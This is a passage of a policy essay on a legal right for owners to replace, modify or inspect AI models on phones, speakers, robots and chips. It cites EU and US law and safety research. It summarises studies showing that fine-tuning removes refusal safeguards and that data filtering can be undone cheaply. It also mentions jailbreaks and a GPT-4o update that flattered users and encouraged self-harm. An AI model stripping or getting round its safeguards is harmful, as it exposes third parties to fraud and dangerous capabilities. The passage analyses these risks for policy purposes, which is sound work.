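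The results may also look better than they would if everyone could make these changes easily. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, and their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. But their blood sugar was already well controlled before they began, and they were willing to set up a medical system with help from volunteers. AndroidAPS makes new users compile the app themselves and complete a series of lessons and tests before it will dose automatically. A law that made replacement software as easy to install as a phone app would help many patients who can't do all that, but it would also remove the obstacles that have kept careless users out.

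## Would letting users change AI models remove protections that others rely on?

A locked controller can limit the damage a replacement heating model does, but some models can do harm through sound or text alone. Suppose a smart speaker can read aloud in any voice, and its model refuses to imitate a real person who has not recorded their consent. The refusal protects other people rather than the speaker's owner, such as a neighbour whose voice a fraudster could otherwise use to ask the neighbour's mother for money.

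TiVo's lock mostly protected TiVo's revenue, so an owner who bypassed it cost the company money but put nobody in danger. The speaker's lock protects people who have never been near the speaker, and GPLv3 gives such people almost no protection. Apart from its exception for harm to a network, it requires the maker to help owners install modified programs, whatever the modification is for. An AI rule with the same terms would require the speaker's maker to help owners install a version that imitates anyone.

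It would be hard to write a rule that allowed only harmless changes. An owner could use fine-tuning to teach a model Welsh or to stop it refusing harmful requests, and the maker can't tell in advance which the owner has in mind. Owners can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode them. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

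### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

How much protection an owner could remove depends on where the safeguard operates:

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What happens once a user controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | In the weights | It lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | It lasts until someone teaches the model that material |
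| Filters on requests and answers | In separate software | The user can run the model without them |
| Monitoring and account bans | On the vendor's servers | The vendor sees nothing and has no account to ban |
| Recall of a faulty model | On the vendor's servers | The user can keep the old copy |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version for everybody. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

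The developer of an open-weight model can still publish rules for its use. But Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models cited an acceptable use policy, and that developers often have no practical way to detect a breach.

A model on a locked phone is somewhere between one offered through an API and one with open weights. If it works offline, the phone's maker may never learn what people ask it. But the maker can keep a filter around the model and replace a faulty version in the next update. An owner who unlocked the phone could remove the filter and refuse the update.

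### How well built-in safeguards survive

So far, people can easily remove the safeguards in a model's weights, which makes a right to modify models much more worrying. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering. For every model, at least one modification made it comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability.

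Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of further training, each of which adjusts the model's weights after a batch of examples. The same defences do much worse when other researchers attack them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps.

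Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what an attacker with expert staff and a seven-figure computing budget could do by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that after this training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and scored about as well as before on general tests.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than adding defences after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents that might relate to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one in unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, with more than ten times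 the resistance of the best defences added after training.

That text amounts to less than 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens originally used to train each model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text and the knowledge to use it could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. In their own experiments, they trained protein models without any examples from viruses. As they had hoped, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. But restoring the missing ability in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, cost only $47 to $79.

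Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering and trained models to do badly at one subject while they were still learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion weights, their method raised the amount from 0.1 million tokens to 2.09 million, roughly 20 times as much. For the smallest model, the increase was only threefold, so the method may work better still on larger ones. The absolute cost was tiny, though:

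6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

The accelerator in the earlier retraining example would finish in about 32 seconds. This figure somewhat understates the protection, because the model still did worse on medical questions at the end of the test than a model that had only been filtered.

Filtering also can't prevent every danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies, such as toxic language. Filtering would not help the speaker owner's neighbour, because a speaker that can read in any voice needs the same skill at imitating voices that a fraudster wants.

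Anyone deciding whether owners should receive a model's weights should therefore assume that some people will run the model without its safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its assessment of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 that people who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts. Most owners would not know how, but one skilled person can publish a modified copy for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

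### What a modified device adds

Removing a safeguard matters less if people can already get an equally capable model without one. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it relied partly on a comparison with o3, one of its closed models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it against o3. The fine-tuned model was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. In simulated attacks on computer networks, every model failed unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds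 that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

The researchers concluded that the release added a small amount of risk. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what was already available, which would mean the added risk was even smaller than they concluded.

An owner who wants a public model that understands Welsh on her smart speaker can already run that model on a laptop, with or without its safeguards. Letting the speaker load it makes the model more convenient to use, but gives her no knowledge she couldn't already get on the laptop.

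A right to modify the maker's own model adds a little more risk, because the owner also needs the weights. A phone model with 3 billion weights is probably no better at anything dangerous than public models of the same size, and much worse than the largest public ones. A smart speaker's model could be an exception if it were unusually good at imitating voices. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If a maker had derived its phone model from a much larger one, publishing the phone model's weights might help attackers find weaknesses in the larger model.

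| What the user receives | What she could already use | Likely new dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to load a public model on her speaker | The same model on a laptop | Almost none |
| The weights of a phone's built-in model | Public models of similar size, and much larger ones | Little, with some exceptions |
| The weights of an unreleased frontier model | Public models that are several months behind | Possibly a great deal |

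Estimates of how far public models trail the frontier vary. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a shorter gap in hacking skills. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

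But the gap can widen suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Three months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

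If a law had required the developers of those frontier models to hand over the weights, attackers would have had them immediately, and no one could have monitored their use or recalled them. Even a few months' delay is valuable, because software companies can use it to find and fix the flaws that the new models can exploit. The $10,080 a month calculated earlier for running a trillion-weight model would not deter a well-funded criminal gang, let alone a government.

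### Where marginal risk can mislead

A comparison with existing models can make a long series of releases look safer than it is. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, each one might seem acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Bengio and colleagues warn about this, and Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider total risk as well as marginal risk. The baseline for marginal risk also depends on the least careful developer, because once one company has published a dangerous model, every other company can say that publishing a similar one adds no risk.

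The comparison also focuses on what a model can do, but convenience matters too. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People modified those generators without any new right to unlock phones, so such a right would add no capability. But if a phone let its owner switch off a safeguard in two taps, people who would never set up an image generator on a PC could remove the safeguard. A law could require phone makers to let owners install another model without requiring such a switch.

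Legislators could also let the owner install what she likes and punish any fraud she commits. The law treats most general-purpose tools this way, and the approach is reasonable for limited harms that the police can trace. It would be a poor way to deal with a biological attack, because punishment would come too late.

Small models may not always be fairly harmless. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High capability level if progress continues at a similar pace. A law requiring that users be able to change models would be safer if it exempted those that tests show to have dangerous capabilities, rather than assuming that any model on a phone is safe.

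Devices that act in the physical world need a separate assessment. A public vision model may be harmless on a laptop, but in a robot lawnmower it controls where the blades go. The model's public availability is not evidence that it is safe in the mower. As with cars and insulin pumps, the danger depends heavily on whether a separate controller can enforce limits that the model cannot override.

### When the vendor's control is the hazard

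The case for locks depends on the vendor being competent and honest, but vendors' safeguards often fail. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Vendors may also fail to keep a model's weights secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Weights are harder to keep secret on consumer devices, because a popular model is on millions of phones and one person who extracts it can share it with everybody.

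A lock also protects everything else the vendor has put into the product. The maker of the talking toy that recommends the company's products could call the lock a child-safety measure, and it would be partly right. Parents can't easily separate the toy's refusal to discuss knives from its advertising, and if they can't change the model, they have to accept both.

Vendors can also be slow to find faults in their models, or keep quiet about them, and outsiders may be unable to check which version they are testing. The faulty GPT-4o update can support arguments both for and against vendor control. Because OpenAI controlled the model, a bad version reached a huge number of people at once, but OpenAI could also withdraw it from all of them. People outside the company had to point out the problem, and they could do so only because the fault showed in ordinary conversation.

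Outsiders who have a model's weights can look for faults that are harder to find. Tse and colleagues expect open release to let researchers check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and to let testers use the same tools as attackers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Even with more scrutiny, a particular fault may go unfound, and finding it doesn't repair the copies already in use. Tan and colleagues say that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded organisations can't keep up the testing and monitoring that a product needs.

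Inspection is easier to reconcile with safety than modification, because a few auditors can inspect a model before anyone publishes the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could reconsider at each stage, which a company could not do if it had to supply the weights with every product from the first day of sale.

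If a handful of companies decide what nearly all models will refuse, they decide what counts as harm for an enormous number of people. A government that wanted to suppress a subject would need to pressure only a few companies. Tse and colleagues count a wider spread of power among the main benefits of open weights, because more countries and organisations can then help develop and govern AI.

A right to replace models fits this argument well, since an owner who distrusts one vendor's safeguards can choose another's. Forced disclosure of frontier weights fits less well because few people can afford to run such a model at scale. Disclosure would at first mostly benefit rival companies and governments, which already have plenty of power. Universities and smaller firms would benefit too, but they could get much of the same benefit by waiting a few months for a comparable public model.

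### Location checks on exported chips

Some locks enforce a government's policy against the owner's wishes. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on such chips.

One way to check a chip's location uses the same exchange of a random number and a signature as remote attestation, except that the server is in a known place and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds over fibre, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away:

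200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but she can't make the signal travel faster. The check fails if she can copy the secret key to another device near the server, so the maker has to lock the chip to stop its own customer from doing so. Customers may reasonably wonder what else the lock can do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors.

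A rule limited to consumer products would not cover most of these chips, because they are in data centres. But a definition like GPLv3's would probably cover powerful graphics cards, even in a data centre. In October 2023 the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card sold to gamers. If the rule let owners replace all the firmware on such a card, they could remove a location check.

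An AI rule need not go that far. To run a different model, an owner must be able to load its weights and use the card's processors, which ordinary graphics cards already allow. She doesn't need to change the firmware that answers location checks, so the maker could lock that part, as a router maker can lock the radio. The rule would also have to stop the maker from using that lock for other purposes, because an update to the location firmware could block any model the maker hadn't approved.

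## Could legislation require what a licence cannot?

A statute could impose a rule like the anti-tivoization clause on every device maker, including one that wrote all its own software and trained its own models. Several laws already give users part of what they would need, though legislators wrote them mainly to promote competition, repair or safety. These laws come closest to giving users a right to replace a model.

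### Rival assistants on Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation 2022/1925, sets rules for gatekeepers, the very large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. Google has had to comply with the Act since 7 March 2024, but rival assistants on Android still couldn't do much of what Google's Gemini could, such as respond to a spoken wake word with the screen off.

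The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) gives the economic argument for intervening. Most people carry only one phone, so an AI company can reach them only through that phone's operating system, whose owner may sell a competing assistant.

The European Commission opened proceedings on AI services in January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page lists 11 features that Google must open free of charge, including on Android phones from other makers. Two matter most to someone who wants a different model on the phone itself. One will let other companies install and run their own on-device models with the same hardware access as Google's, and let other apps share those models. The other will let these companies work in the background on the same terms as Google.

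Rival services must also get the same performance from Google's built-in models, including Gemini Nano, as Google's own services do. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the April draft also let companies customise these models, which would be a small right to modify. The Commission's summary of the final decision doesn't mention customising.

Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and a year longer to let several assistants listen for different wake words at once.

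Google keeps some control in the meantime and afterwards. It may require companies to get certified before using the five features that let an assistant read data from other apps, act inside them or change the phone's settings. Wolters Kluwer objects that these are the features a rival most needs, and that a condition such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" is too vague to check. Google can also suspend a certified assistant temporarily, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper may not exclude other companies merely because it doesn't trust them.

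The Commission may think that an assistant that acts by itself is riskier than the connected devices in Apple's case. That distinction is fair, since an assistant that can read messages and place orders could do a lot of damage. But Google competes with the companies it will certify, so an independent body should make the final decision. At least installing an on-device model is not among the five restricted features.

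Google warned that giving outside apps deep access would bypass hardware safety protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has since challenged the decision at the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds. Google also considers Android already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

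According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the procedure that produced the decision can't lead to a fine. However, a separate finding that Google broke the Act can lead to one. A week later, the Commission fined Google for two other breaches, as it announced in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

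The decision's main weakness for the phone's owner is that it gives access to companies that provide services rather than to her. She benefits if one of them offers a good Welsh model, but to use a model she has fine-tuned herself, she has to turn it into an app or find an app that will load it. The Act also covers only gatekeepers, which normally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't apply to a toy company or a small maker of smart speakers.

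In April 2022, the Free Software Foundation Europe and dozens of other organisations published an open letter asking EU legislators to give device owners a universal right to install any software on any device. They also asked for makers to publish the source code of drivers and tools under a free licence, which would help an owner who can't get a compiler for her speaker's accelerator. The EU has not adopted the proposal. A law this broad would need rules for the parts of a device that enforce safety limits.

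### Repair laws and software locks

Like GPLv3, repair laws require makers to provide things that owners need. Communications of the ACM's *Fighting for the Right to Repair* reports that 46 American states have introduced or passed repair legislation, though many of the bills never became law. California's law has been in force since July 2024. The White House (2023) summarised it as requiring makers of consumer electronics and appliances to provide the parts, tools and documentation needed for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. Apple said it would follow the law's terms nationwide.

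Some states also restrict software locks. A phone can recognise the serial number of its original screen and disable features if someone fits another one, a practice called parts pairing. EFF lists Oregon's law of March 2024 as the first in the United States to ban it.

A speaker that rejects every model its maker hasn't signed works in much the same way. But a court would probably not count a model as a replacement part, because these laws are mainly about physical components. They are also about restoring a product to its earlier condition, so they probably wouldn't cover installing a new model to make a speaker understand Welsh if it never could before.

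The EU's repair directive (2024/1799) has the same limitation. Member states had to apply it from 31 July 2026. Article 5 bars manufacturers from impeding repair through contracts, hardware or software unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. The ban covers listed products such as phones, tablets and washing machines, but not smart speakers.

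These laws might help an owner after a bad update. If a June update ruined dictation, reinstalling the May version would restore the phone to its earlier condition, so a maker that blocked the old version would arguably be impeding a repair.

### Breaking the lock under section 1201

If a device's maker won't help, its owner might try to break the lock herself. In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act has banned people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works since 1998. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ban applies even if she infringes no copyright afterwards. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, decrypting only the weights might be lawful. But the same lock usually protects the operating system, which is certainly copyrighted.

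The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. Under the standard in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not harm lawful uses. The current exemptions, which took effect in October 2024, let owners of phones, tablets and home voice assistants break a lock to run lawfully obtained applications, so the speaker's owner could probably install a Welsh model and a program to run it.

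The exemption for repairing consumer devices doesn't cover improvements, although the one for vehicles allows some modifications. In the same round, the Copyright Office refused a general exemption for industrial devices but granted one for equipment used to prepare food in shops and restaurants, according to IP Update's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*. It also let people access the operating data of vehicles they own or lease.

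These exemptions allow the owner to break the lock, but the law still bans supplying her with a tool made mainly for that purpose. Mandel and colleagues think this has left most lock-breaking to specialists who can build their own tools. AI coding agents may change that, because they are general-purpose products that can write such a tool for an individual owner. Mandel and colleagues doubt that the ban covers a truly general-purpose AI system, but they think a product built for cloning apps would be at greater risk of violating it.

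Mandel and colleagues describe four ways the law could respond: do nothing, tighten the restrictions, remove them for AI-assisted reverse engineering, or tie the freedom to reverse engineer to ownership of the device. They don't endorse any of these. The last would be closest to GPLv3, since it would give a customer rights over the speaker in her kitchen but not over the company's server.

Even so, permission to break a lock helps an owner much less than Installation Information does. The maker doesn't have to provide keys or documentation, and its next update can lock the owner out again.

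Exemptions also expire. The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering those for October 2027 to October 2030. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Office agreed to fast-track every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, to which Philips and the trade association AdvaMed had objected. That exemption remains in force for almost another year, and the Office could still renew it. But a hospital can't rely on an exemption that may end after three years when it buys a scanner to use for ten years.

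### Who may inspect a model

AI researchers used the same procedure to seek a right to inspect, through an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. The Copyright Office refused it in October 2024, although the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had supported an exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, attributed the researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official at the Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

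Perlmutter was right about models behind an API. If a company closes a researcher's account because of her test questions, permission to break locks won't reopen it. Perlmutter's reasoning is less convincing for an encrypted model on a phone that the researcher has bought. An existing exemption covers security research, but it may not cover research on a toy that steers children towards its maker's products, since the toy may not have a security flaw.

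The petition period for the current round closed on 24 August 2026. Researchers who didn't file a petition would have to wait for exemptions that begin in October 2030.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, lets regulators inspect AI models and systems. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, when the developer's documents aren't enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. National authorities also get access to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems. Officials must keep what they learn confidential.

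None of this lets a parent examine a talking toy, and a regulator with the right to examine it may not have the staff to do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that organisations using AI can't inspect the models and that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate them, so both rely on what the provider tells them.

### Security duties and liability

Makers may say that they need locks to comply with security law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) has required makers to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027. It will then require them to protect a product's programs against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". A lock that the user can open seems compatible with this requirement, but the maker would still have to consider who else might open it, such as a thief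 or an abusive partner.

The AI Act can make someone who modifies an AI system responsible as its provider. Article 25 does this to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. For general-purpose models, Commission guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the 3-billion-weight model in the earlier retraining example, the threshold would be:

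1.8 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 6 × 10²² operations

Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 333,000 times less. A household won't cross the threshold by accident. A hospital that changes a diagnostic system has more reason for concern, because Article 25 looks at how the change affects the system, however little computation it takes.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will also apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A robot company could reasonably fear having to pay for accidents caused by a model the owner installed.

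The Directive reduces that risk considerably. A manufacturer generally isn't liable for a defect that probably didn't exist when it supplied the product, unless the cause was still within its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, which might help a company that opened a lock only because a statute required it to.

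Responsibility for some accidents would still be hard to determine. If the owner's model drives a robot too fast and the original brakes are weak, both may have contributed, and each side will blame the other. Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible case. She might then learn more about the model than an ordinary customer could.

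### Trade secrets and export controls

A right to modify the maker's own model requires access to its weights, which the maker may consider a trade secret. Trade secret law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought and learn how it works. Mandel and colleagues suggest that AI may make this so easy that software in consumer products no longer counts as secret, and that companies will have to keep code away from users to protect it. If the same is true of weights, more companies may move their models to servers, where a rule for devices can't help users.

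In the United States, a law that forced companies to publish weights could also be unconstitutional. The government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given regulators data about its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing the data could be a taking if the law promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it, but not if Monsanto knew at the time that the government might disclose it.

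Legislators might therefore apply a disclosure rule only to future models, so that companies would know the terms before selling them, but that might not be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. The lead opinion did not accept that companies had agreed to publication by selling cigarettes in the state. Developers might also argue that forced publication violates their freedom of speech.

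A rule that only required a speaker to accept the owner's model would avoid most of this, because the maker would only have to disclose how a model connects to the rest of the speaker.

A government may also want to prevent the disclosure that a right to modify would require. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the forced withdrawal as part of a de facto licensing system.

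Customers with their own copies could have kept using the models during those 19 days. That would have been good or bad depending on whether the government had a sound reason for the order. Either way, a government that wants to keep the power to issue such orders will not give every customer the weights of a frontier model.

### A right to repair AI

Rumman Chowdhury, cofounder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, has proposed a right to repair AI. In her TED talk, *Your right to repair AI systems*, she describes farmers who fought to repair their own AI-powered tractors, according to the talk's summary. She proposes that everyone should be able to report problems, patch updates or even retrain AI systems for their own purposes.

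A right to report problems is by far the easiest of these to put into law, because a company only has to provide a form and someone who must answer it. Retraining requires either the weights or an adapter service, as well as somewhere to run the result.

The comparison with tractors is limited because a tractor usually has one owner, and people broadly agree on what it should do. They don't agree on what a chatbot should say about religion or abortion, so a change that one user considers a repair could seem like a fault to another.

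The person harmed by an AI system may not be its user. A rejected job applicant, for example, can't retrain the employer's model. *The Law of Stop* notes that laws on automated decisions give people a right to contest the decision, and considers this the right design for loans and grades because the person wants the decision revisited and doesn't need to halt the model. That is true for the rejected applicant, but the model may make the same mistake with the next one, so a right to report the fault would also help. Contest rights can also be weak. Colorado offers human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

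### Turning GPLv3's terms into a statute

A statute based on the anti-tivoization clause could begin with a rule like this:

*A company that supplies a consumer device, permanently or for a fixed term, and can still change the AI model inside it must let the person who has the device install another model or an altered one, and use it for the same tasks.*

The maker would not have to reveal the model's weights. If it can change the model through adapters, it would have to allow the owner's adapters too. It could lock a part that protects other people, but would have to justify the lock to a regulator. It would not have to hand over models that tests show to have dangerous capabilities.

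GPLv3's limit to consumer products made sense because individual buyers have little bargaining power, but small businesses often have little too. A café can't negotiate with the maker of its coffee machine any better than a family can, and the American exemption for food equipment suggests that such businesses also have trouble with locks. A statute could cover devices that makers sell to small businesses on standard terms, and leave hospitals and banks to negotiate.

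A maker shouldn't have to support a model that the owner installs, for example by correcting a Welsh model's grammar. But if the maker could respond by stopping security updates for the whole speaker, few owners would dare to change anything. The statute should require updates to continue for the parts that the owner hasn't changed, unless her change makes that impossible.

GPLv3 leaves it unclear whether a maker may cut a modified device off from the maker's online services. The maker pays to run its remote model, so it should be free to refuse requests from a modified assistant if that model was part of the assistant the owner replaced. It should not be free to cut off the owner's music or alarms too. If it blocks a device for security reasons, it should have to give a reason that someone independent can review. The DMA decision does not require this much of Google when it suspends an assistant.

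If the law exempted devices that nobody can modify, a company could avoid the rule by fixing the model in silicon. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act makes that less attractive, because makers must be able to deal with vulnerabilities during the product's support period, normally at least five years. Even so, the exemption should cover only the parts of a device that nobody can modify.

### The rule applied to four products

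| Product | Replace the model | Modify the model | Inspect the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone assistant | Yes | Partly, through adapters or public weights | Mostly through regulators |
| Leased home robot | Yes, except for parts with a justified safety lock | Partly, with the same exception | Mostly through regulators |
| Hospital system | Only if the hospital negotiates it | Only if the hospital negotiates it | Regulators, and auditors if the contract allows |
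| Chatbot | No, but the user can switch services | Only if the provider offers it | Regulators and selected auditors |

The phone assistant is the easiest case. From August 2027, the DMA decision should give other companies much of the access they need on Android phones in the EU. The statute would let the owner load a model file herself, and it would cover phones from companies that aren't gatekeepers. The maker could still lock the radio and the payment system, and leave the model out of the report the phone sends to her bank.

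Suppose a family leases a household robot for two years. The family has possession for a fixed term, so the rule applies. But the company will lease the robot to someone else afterwards, so it needs a reliable way to restore the original software. This statute should require makers to provide one, which GPLv3 does not.

The company could lock a controller that limits the robot's speed and grip, but a rule for when an old man is too unsteady to lift is much harder to specify. The company might therefore persuade the regulator to let it lock the lifting model and leave the speech model open. The family wouldn't become a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive by changing the speech model for its own use, though ordinary negligence law might still apply if the robot hurt a visitor.

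The statute would also have to say that a rolling monthly lease counts. Otherwise companies would probably stop offering two-year ones.

The rule alone changes nothing for the hospital. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys the servers, so it can ask then for the right to install another vendor's model. If the system helps to diagnose patients, a right to change it wouldn't release the hospital from its duties as a provider under the AI Act. One doctor should not be able to alter a model that all her colleagues use, but she needs a way to report errors and overrule the system. A patient needs a human to review a decision about his care.

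The chatbot's user never has the device that runs the model, so the rule gives her nothing. Other laws could help her switch providers. The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025 and requires providers of cloud services to let customers take their data and digital assets to a competitor. The Act probably covers many AI services, so a publisher could take its prompts, documents and training examples with it. It is less clear whether the publisher could also demand an adapter that the provider had trained for it, and the adapter would be useless without the provider's model.
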